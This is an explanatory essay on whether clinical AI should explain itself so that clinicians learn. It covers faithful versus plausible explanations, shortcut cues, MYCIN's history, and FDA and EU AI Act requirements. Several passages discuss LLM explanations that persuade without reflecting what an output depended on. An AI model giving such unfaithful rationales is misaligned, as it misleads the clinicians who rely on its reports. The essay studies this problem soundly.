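# Should clinical AI explain its reasoning so that clinicians can learn from it, and what can its explanations show?

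## What is an explanation from a clinical AI, and what counts as learning from it?

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to detect, diagnose, predict or advise in patient care. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets during training by working through many past cases. For a new patient, the model often gives only a result, such as a probability or a diagnosis. Many clinicians and educators also want reasons, so that doctors can check the software and learn from it instead of losing skill by relying on it. Researchers in this area use "explanation" and "learning" in narrower senses than the everyday ones.

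### Three kinds of system

An image classifier scores an image for one or more findings. In breast screening, for example, classifiers score mammograms for signs of cancer and help sort them for radiologists to read. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, cites the first randomised trial of AI-supported screen reading, in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44.3%.

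A risk score such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore works from the patient's record. It estimates the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who suspects a serious infection orders it like a laboratory test. The model takes up to 22 measurements, including blood pressure, temperature, white cell count and two blood markers of infection and inflammation, and returns a probability and one of four risk bands. The results screen lists the data that most affected the score. In 2024 it became the first AI diagnostic for sepsis authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026). Several of these researchers work for the developer.

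A large language model (LLM) is trained on text, and often images, and answers in natural language. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that uses an LLM to work on difficult cases. It starts from the opening description of a patient, retrieves two similar cases from a collection of more than 6,000, and runs up to 25 searches over 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers. Then it writes a differential diagnosis, a reasoned list of the conditions that could account for the findings, and narrates a set of slides. CaBot's output already includes reasons, whereas the mammogram software and the sepsis score produce numbers, and any reasons for those numbers have to come from another source.

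### From input to output

Software represents a chest X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network, the type of model behind most image classifiers and LLMs, passes those numbers through a stack of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, f is the rule, and b, like the weights, is an adjustable number. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network's final output is a single number, such as 0.91 for pneumonia.

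The weights start as random numbers. During training, the computer runs a labelled film through the network, measures how far the score is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over thousands or millions of films. No programmer enters a rule about what pneumonia looks like. An LLM works on the same principle, with fragments of words turned into numbers. It outputs a probability for each possible next fragment. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

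Training favours any cue that lowers the error, medical or not. Suppose a hospital's staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints a mark in the corner of the film. The mark then predicts pneumonia in that hospital's data. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease.

A doctor cannot tell whether the model relies on the mark simply by inspecting its weights. Anyone with access to the software can print them out, but each weight is only a number on a connection between two units, and its effect depends on the other weights and on the film. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the opacity of these networks to this nested, non-linear structure. Their size makes the problem worse. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence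 of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that diagnostic models often contain millions of weights, far more than anyone can hold in mind, so inspecting them would not help a doctor understand a result. One cannot work forward from the training data either, because small changes in the data, even in the order of the cases, can alter the final weights.

Random forests, like neural networks, can be opaque. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, for example, is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of them a chain of yes-or-no questions about the patient's measurements. A person can follow one tree, but it is much harder to follow how all the trees together produce a single probability.

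### Models one can read, and accounts added afterwards

Some models, called inherently interpretable, need no separate explanation because they are simple enough for a person to see how the inputs produce the output. For example, the qSOFA score, a bedside tool for patients with suspected sepsis, has three criteria (consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure), and a patient who meets any two is marked as high-risk. A doctor who doubts the result can see at once which criteria produced it.

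That clarity can come with weaker predictions. Watson and colleagues compared the two tools on 6,027 hospital encounters. The ImmunoScore reached 0.82 and qSOFA 0.67, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means every patient with sepsis is ranked above every patient without it. The ImmunoScore also used many more measurements, so the comparison doesn't show that readability itself reduces accuracy. Gerdes notes that the link between model complexity and accuracy is not straightforward, and that a simple model can do very well on some data.

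If people cannot interpret a model directly, developers can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model gives its output. For images, this is often a heat map (also called a saliency map), a coloured overlay marking the regions the procedure scored as important to the output. For patient records, it is often a feature attribution, a set of numbers dividing the model's output among its inputs. If the model's predicted risk is 35% for the average patient and 60% for this one, an attribution might assign 15 of the extra 25 percentage points to a blood marker, 8 to the breathing rate and 2 to the platelet count.

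LLMs fit this division poorly. The same network produces both the answer and the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that an LLM writes before or with its answer, so the explanation does not come from a separate procedure. But this text is not the calculation itself. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, treats any rationale that an opaque system generates as one more output to evaluate, not as a substitute for verifying the system.

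### Faithful and plausible

A faithful explanation correctly reports what the model's output depended on. A plausible explanation convinces a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. An invented case shows how an explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

A seventy-year-old woman has a cough, and staff X-ray her in bed with a portable machine. The film shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung and the machine's mark in one corner. A neural network scores the film 0.91 for pneumonia. When an engineer paints out the haze, the score is still 0.90. Painting out the mark instead lowers it to 0.20, so the network's output for this film depended on the mark.

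The radiologist now asks for a heat map. If it colours the haze, she accepts the result because she would have pointed to the same spot herself. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If the map colours the corner mark, it looks absurd to her, and she may well decide that the overlay software has a fault. Yet that map is faithful, and it is the one that could protect the next patient, who has the mark on her film and clear lungs. A faithful explanation shows where a result came from, but a result can be right for a bad reason, so the seventy-year-old may still have pneumonia.

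The engineer's experiment matters because the radiologist could not have settled the question by looking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the paper from which many later writers take the distinction, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even if users do better with an explanation than without one, that does not prove it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what the answer depended on.

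Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, measured for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and they include models that their designers call inherently interpretable. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) instead holds that such models are faithful by design. This is plainly right for a model as small as qSOFA, because the written rule is the whole model. Jacovi and Goldberg's position is stronger for large networks with one readable component, where someone still has to show that this component drives the output.

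The gap between plausible and faithful explanations is easy to overlook with LLMs because their explanations read so well. Buckley and colleagues gave five physicians pairs of case discussions, one by Dr. CaBot and one by the expert who had originally presented the case, and asked which was which. The physicians were right in 16 of 62 trials, worse than chance, and they rated Dr. CaBot's discussions higher, including for how well each diagnosis was justified. This is strong evidence that the explanations were plausible, but it doesn't show what the model's diagnoses depended on. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train LLMs favours convincing explanations, and suggests that tuning models on human feedback may work against faithful ones. There is also no settled way to measure faithfulness. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so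 they rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

### Four purposes

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on why someone wants it. The survey by Markus and colleagues is organised around this idea. Engineers want explanations so they can find and repair faults, while clinicians have four other uses for them.

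One use of an explanation is to check a single result. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study in HIV care, a participant expected to open the explanation only when the AI's risk rating clashed with their own impression of the patient. The explanation needs to be faithful for this use, because an unfaithful one can hide the fault the clinician is looking for. Clinicians who open explanations only when they disagree with the AI also won't see its reasons when they agree.

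One purpose of an explanation is to help doctors decide how much to trust the tool across many patients. The aim is appropriate trust, as *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* puts it in summarising an earlier review, rather than as much trust as possible. An explanation that makes doctors more confident in a poor model does harm. A record of how often the tool is right, and for which patients, also helps doctors decide how much to trust it, and may do so better than an explanation.

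Patients may also ask why a treatment is recommended. Gerdes discusses a hypothetical system, accurate but opaque, that recommends a double mastectomy for a woman. If her physician cannot explain the recommendation, the two of them cannot weigh it together and she cannot give informed consent. Gerdes concludes that an incomplete post-hoc explanation is enough if the system has passed proper clinical testing. Justifying care also takes more than explaining the software. Hatherley and colleagues report the objection that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that anyone ought to accept that output, and they concede that this would be true even of a perfectly faithful explanation.

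The remaining purpose of an explanation is to teach the clinician. A senior nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that junior staff, who are still learning, need explanations more than their seniors do. Samek and colleagues had a more ambitious aim when they listed "learning from the system" among the reasons for explainable AI. Their example was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move no expert expected. They believed professional players had since adopted its strategies.

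To teach established medicine, an explanation has to be medically true, but it need not show how the model reached its score. The heat map over the haze could help a student recognise pneumonia even though the score came from the corner mark. An explanation meant to teach what the model has picked up from the data has to be faithful to the model, because otherwise the student learns something the model never used.

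### Learning, and doing better with help

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. In *Learning Versus Performance* (2015), Soderstrom and Bjork define learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during or right after practice, and it can fluctuate temporarily.

Learning and performance can each change without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer errors. Another never found food and made the most errors. The third found food only from day 11. Until then, these rats made as many errors as the group that never found food, but once the food appeared, their errors quickly fell to about the level of the group that had always found it. They had been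 learning the maze before their performance showed it. Soderstrom and Bjork also review the reverse case, in which people improve during practice but retain little. The conditions that produce the most errors in practice often produce the most learning, so a tool designed to prevent errors may also limit what its users learn.

Assisted performance is how well a clinician does with a clinical AI, and unaided performance is how well the same clinician does without it. Learning from the AI means a lasting gain in unaided performance or knowledge. For example, a trainee might find 70 of 100 fractures alone and 88 with the AI. Three months later, she reads a new set of equally difficult films without the AI. If she still finds only 70, the AI improved her performance while she was using it, but she learned nothing from it. A score of 79 would show that she had learned, but the gain may have come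 only from three months of practice, so a fair test also needs trainees who spent those months without the AI. Testing whether the explanations in particular helped requires another group who saw the AI's results without explanations.

A test given right after training can pick up effects that soon fade. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* describes the two usual remedies, a retention test given after a break of hours or days and a transfer test in which the learner applies the skill in a different situation.

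Four terms describe what can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Greengrass uses the term more broadly, to include missing a problem because no alert appeared. The other three terms, set out in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), concern what clinicians can do on their own. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the clinician once had. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the task during training. Quinn (2026) stresses in *AI In Dental Education* that such a student may look fluent as long as the AI is available. Mis-skilling is learning an AI's errors as if they were correct, as when a student comes to believe that the corner mark is a sign of pneumonia.

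A single unaided test cannot always distinguish deskilling from never-skilling, since a clinician who has lost a skill and one who never formed it may both fail. Greengrass predicts that retraining would reveal the difference, because someone who once had the skill should relearn it faster than someone learning it for the first time.

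## Where does the demand for explanations come from, and what do regulators require?

The demand goes back at least to the 1970s, when a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its developers wanted it to explain its advice, partly so that doctors would accept it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that experts, and non-experts seeking advice, would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. The developers also hoped that newcomers to the field would learn from the explanations.

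### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its developers had collected from experts. For example, one rule was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule had a certainty of 0.8, where 1 means definite.

The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules for identifying organisms and tried them in turn. If a rule depended on a fact the program did not yet have, finding that fact became a new goal, often with its own rules. When only the physician could supply a fact, the program printed a question. It kept a branching record of every goal, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded.

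Instead of answering a question, the physician could type WHY. In a revised version of the 1977 paper, *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott and colleagues reproduce a session in which the program's question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. WHY moves one step up the record, to the rule that needed this fact. The program prints its goal, to determine the organism's category, and then the rule. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY moves up another step, to a different rule that uses the category to help identify the organism.

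HOW moves down the record. When the physician types HOW for the claim about oxygen, the program identifies the rule that led to it and the certainty that rule contributed. For the staining result, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

These explanations were faithful, because the program printed the same rules it had used to reach its conclusions. They were also narrow, because the answer to WHY could only show which rule needed the requested fact and what that rule concluded. A physician could not find out why the rule was medically sound or why the program considered one possibility before another. Often there was no medical reason for the order, since MYCIN tried its rules in the sequence in which people had entered them.

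### What physicians wanted

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians about what they expected from computer advisers. Shortliffe had helped create MYCIN. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who returned a mailed questionnaire, which had a 41% response rate.

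The physicians rated 15 possible features from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions scored highest, averaging 1.42, followed by being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45 and never making an error in treatment −0.25, so these physicians valued explanations more than perfect accuracy.

None of the 15 statements concerned what a doctor might learn from the system, though one was about the program learning from medical experts. Another was that a system should significantly reduce the technical knowledge physicians have to learn and remember. Its average rating was close to zero (−0.08) and the answers were widely spread, which suggests that the physicians were divided. Teach and Shortliffe instead took the result to mean that doctors did not want to know less just because a computer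 was available. On a separate set of questions, the physicians leaned slightly towards thinking that such systems would not lead to "cookbook medicine" and weaker judgement.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even a very accurate one. Their survey can't establish this, because nobody had to choose between an accurate system without explanations and a less accurate one with them. The sample was also local, and the researchers concede in a footnote that they can't generalise with certainty to the whole country, though elsewhere they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

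They advised developers that a system should justify itself in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", which is a request for plausible explanations. This did little harm with MYCIN, because a persuasive explanation still came from the rules the program had used. But developers of a neural network can satisfy the same request with an unfaithful explanation.

### Rules that diagnosed well and taught badly

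Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, tested the hope that they could teach by building GUIDON, a tutor that used MYCIN's rules to instruct medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, he describes his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student, although the rules were good enough for MYCIN to perform well.

One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight years old. The program can apply the rule from the patient's age alone, but the rule leaves out the reasons, which a student needs. The drug settles in the child's developing bones through chelation, a chemical process, and it also blackens the permanent teeth. People regard blackened teeth as undesirable, so the doctor chooses another drug.

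A student who knows this chain can tell when to break the rule. Suppose a child has an infection that may be fatal, and tetracycline is the drug most likely to cure it. A student who has memorised only the rule will withhold the drug, while one who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth will probably give it.

Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or could justify it only slowly and tentatively. The experts who supplied the rules left out the steps between the child's age and the decision out of familiarity, not carelessness. Those steps are the same every time, so an experienced doctor has no reason to go through them. A program that reproduces how an expert works will therefore tend to leave out the steps a beginner doesn't know.

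It is also hard to know how much to put back. The tetracycline chain could extend down to the chemistry of how the drug binds. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already know, so the right length depends on the student. Most people already know that blackened teeth are bad, so for them the explanation can stop there.

A false explanation can still help a student remember a correct association. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the story, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. Such an explanation may mislead a student who tries to reason further from it.

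MYCIN was also a poor model of diagnostic method. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, hospital infection, throat and ear infections, a removed spleen and burns, and a student won't find a plan behind that sequence. At a higher level, MYCIN did follow a sensible plan. For example, it established that there was an infection before considering which bacteria might be responsible. But that plan was implicit in the order of the conditions inside the rules, mixed in with the medical content, so GUIDON couldn't teach it.

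Clancey and Letsinger therefore reorganised the knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the medical facts separate from the plan for using them. The facts included an explicit hierarchy of diseases, with labels such as "unusual causes". The plan consisted of rules that mentioned no particular disease, such as considering common causes first and then unusual ones. If the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up its unusual causes and investigated each one. Before checking for a low white-cell count, it checked whether anything had weakened the patient's defences, as a physician would. A tutor could now state the plan in words and apply it to other diseases.

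Explaining the causal reasons behind the rules took separate work. Clancey describes another program that restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. An organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know how the bacteria got from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

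Clancey closely studied MYCIN's rules and how physicians explain themselves. He identified what the program's explanations lacked but did not measure what students learned. His argument is still a warning to anyone who hopes to learn from clinical AI. MYCIN's explanations were faithful and presented its rules in readable English, yet he argued that a student could not learn diagnosis from them.

The remedy also depended on the physicians who had written the rules, because converting the rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with them. Clancey later recalled that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". It took him more than a decade to see that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. Nobody wrote the weights of a neural network, so researchers have no author to consult about what they mean.

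### United States: a basis that professionals can review

Philosophers disagree about whether a good enough track record could make reasons unnecessary, but US law gives developers an incentive to provide them. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require companies to get clearance or approval before selling them.

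Under the U.S. Code, software for health professionals escapes the definition only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
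- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives recommendations about them.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

Under these conditions, a developer who cannot let professionals review the basis of the software's advice may still sell the software, but has to treat it as a device. The government can also bring exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. In making that finding, it must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

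The FDA publishes non-binding guidance on how it interprets the conditions, so that developers know what to expect. Critics of the 2022 version complained that the agency was adding requirements with no clear basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026, and its commissioner, Makary, announced the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency did not seek public comment, which they consider unusual for a revision of this size. The current text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and makes one minor correction.

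Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives a single, specific diagnostic or treatment output is still a device, because the agency holds that such an output goes beyond supporting a professional's judgement. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Small changes to such software can make it subject to enforcement again, as these pairs of examples from the guidance show.

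| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA continues its oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report and a diagnosis from a radiologist's own findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
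| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

Software that reads images is always a device, so developers of mammogram software can't avoid device regulation by adding a heat map. Developers of LLMs that work from written cases have more to gain from explanations. The FDA's examples include software that offers a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, so an LLM could avoid device regulation if it also met the condition about independent review.

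Urgent uses don't meet that condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA's example is software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's data and sends an alert. A modern MYCIN would likewise probably count as a device when it advised on meningitis, since a doctor in that emergency may not have time to get its reasoning by repeatedly typing WHY.

For less urgent uses, the FDA recommends that developers give professionals information mostly about the tool as a whole: its purpose, the data it needs, its general method, the patients whose data went into it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant information for the individual patient and point out anything missing or unexpected in the data. The FDA expects all this in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. A developer may use a different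 approach if it allows an independent review.

The guidance includes an example of software that fails. The software uses information in the patient's record to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. But the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

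With that last point, the FDA comes close to asking for a faithful explanation, but it gives no method for checking that the variables on the screen are the ones the output depended on. A plausible but inaccurate list might pass.

Under the statute and the guidance, the purpose of the review is for professionals to use their own judgement. Neither names clinician learning as a purpose. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, and in its examples of software that passes, it expects professionals to already have enough time and training. The safeguard relies on clinical skill but does nothing to maintain it, so it would weaken if working with AI eroded that skill.

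### European Union: transparency and human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places requirements directly on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include medical devices that use AI, if device law requires an outside body to assess them before sale.

Article 13 of the 2024 text requires the provider, usually the developer, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that provide information relevant to explaining the output. The article doesn't prescribe a type of explanation, and "where applicable" leaves room for systems that offer very little explanation.

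Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override a result. An explanation may help with some of these tasks, but the article is about control over the system.

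Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a right to an explanation, and it covers the person affected by a decision, in medicine usually the patient. That person can ask the deployer for an explanation if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital might be able to do that without knowing how the model reached its output.

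Most medical devices fall outside Article 86 because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. An X-ray classifier is normally high-risk because it is a product under EU device law, not because Annex III lists its use. A patient whose doctor relied on it would have no right to an explanation under this article. Annex III includes some health care uses, such as triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health services. A medical device with one of those uses could come under Article 86.

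The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The European Parliament backed the delay to allow time for the technical standards and support measures that companies need. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

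The requirements for medical devices may also change before then. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, a commentary on the political agreement behind the amendment, reports that machinery was fully exempted from direct application of the Act but medical devices were not. It predicts that device makers will have to comply with both the Act and the existing device laws. But the preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), provides for the European Commission to limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. Articles 13 and 14 might therefore apply to medical devices in a reduced form.

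None of these three articles names clinician learning as a purpose. The Act does deal with learning in Article 4, on AI literacy, which the preamble describes as the skills people need to make informed decisions about deploying AI. Before the amendment, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development. A hospital could meet this duty by teaching its radiologists when the software tends to fail, without checking whether they were learning any radiology from it or forgetting what they already knew.

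## Is accuracy enough, or do clinicians also need reasons?

Neither US nor EU law names clinician learning as a reason for AI to explain itself, so the case for it has to rest on argument. The argument has three premises:

1. Some AI systems now diagnose better than doctors do.
2. Doctors must still catch the systems' errors and sometimes work without them, so they need to keep up their own knowledge and skill.
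3. Explanations pass on what a system knows.

If all three premises hold, clinical AI should explain its results so that doctors can learn from them. Some critics reject the second because they think a good track record is enough or expect doctors to manage without certain skills. Others reject the third because they doubt explanations reveal much about the system.

### How well the best systems diagnose

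MAI-DxO, a system that uses an LLM to work through a case step by step, provides strong recent evidence for the first premise. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results on 22 October, the day *Science* published the study. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases. Individual doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

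The complex cases in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. An order for "blood work" is too vague, for example, so the doctor has to name the test. If the original article doesn't mention that test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the doctor was on the wrong track.

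Another LLM scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's care would stay largely the same. Physicians flagged 8 of 508 gatekeeper replies as possible problems but decided that none gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the scoring LLM on five, usually because its score was too low.

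In MAI-DxO, a single LLM plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, and another picks the tests that best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The fourth keeps costs down, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. A student who read this debate would find the sort of diagnostic plan that Clancey could not find in MYCIN's questions, although the debate might still not accurately reflect what the final diagnosis depended on.

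The study has limits as evidence about clinical work. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists, and that simulated cases can't show whether patients would do better. The gatekeeper also supplied examination findings already described in clinical terms, whereas at the bedside a clinician has to feel the abdomen and decide whether it is tender. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

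Another study in *Science*, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency department cases. The first premise is therefore well supported for diagnosis from findings that someone else has collected.

### Could a track record replace reasons?

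In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works, and they are justified because trials have shown that it helps. On this view, good testing can also justify using an opaque AI, even if it gives doctors no reasons for its advice.

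Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. The opposing Explanation View holds that clinicians are justified in using an opaque result only if they have a post-hoc explanation of it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also favour validation in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Holm reports that they want developers to test a system on as many different populations as possible and to show that it improves patients' health without disproportionately affecting marginalised groups.

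Testing of that kind can find faults that a doctor would miss. The hypothetical pneumonia model that relied on a mark in the corner of the film would do well in the hospital that supplied its training data, but its accuracy would fall in hospitals whose machines print no such mark. Staff would learn that something was wrong without seeing an explanation, though they would still need an engineer to find the cause.

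London's argument challenges one half of the second premise. If testing has established how often a system errs, doctors may not need to check each result by weighing its reasons. But his argument is about what justifies using a result, and it doesn't address what doctors should know when they have to work without the system.

Relying on a track record is also harder when the doctor has an opinion. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while an opaque model with a better record than hers recommends another. If she sticks with her choice, she knowingly does what is probably worse for the patient. If she defers, she gives up her judgement without finding out what was wrong with it, so she may repeat the mistake with her next patient.

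An invented example shows how a system's reasons could help or harm. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the system is right for 90 of 100 patients and the doctor for 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 patients, and the system will be right in 27 of those cases and the doctor in 7. If she always defers to the system, 90 patients will get the right diagnosis. If its reasons allowed her to identify the 7 cases where it was wrong and she was right, the total would rise to 97. But the reasons could also lead her to reject some of the 27 correct diagnoses, and if she wrongly overruled the system more than 7 times, the total would fall below the 90 she could get by always deferring.

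Holm's reply to the Validation View resembles Gerdes's point about the double mastectomy. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but argues that when doctor and patient decide together, the doctor needs to understand why the system made its recommendation, because its accuracy doesn't determine how much weight the patient's values should have. This is a good argument for explaining some treatment recommendations, but the patient may need the risks and benefits of each option more than an explanation of the model. The argument also gives no reason to think the doctor will learn anything lasting.

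### Reasons as a way to keep skill

Lim and colleagues argue that transparency benefits doctors by helping them learn, whereas ethicists usually defend it as something doctors owe to patients. They call a model transparent if a practitioner can realistically find out what its outputs are based on. Such a model allows "critical engagement", in which the doctor weighs the model's reasons as she would a colleague's and then keeps or changes her own view.

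In one of their examples, a doctor disagrees with a model about treatment and sees that its recommendation rests partly on the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and changes her mind after learning that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic predisposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. An opaque model could have led her to the same treatment, but she would not have learned about the predisposition.

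Lim and colleagues also expect critical engagement to protect against automation bias and deskilling. Doctors who can't tell why a model went wrong may stop using it after a few errors, or stop checking it and defer every time. Reasons give doctors something to check, and checking exercises their skill. Lim and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but add that the results depended on the type of explanation and the field. These studies also don't establish that doctors learn, because doctors can rely less on the AI without getting better at working unaided.

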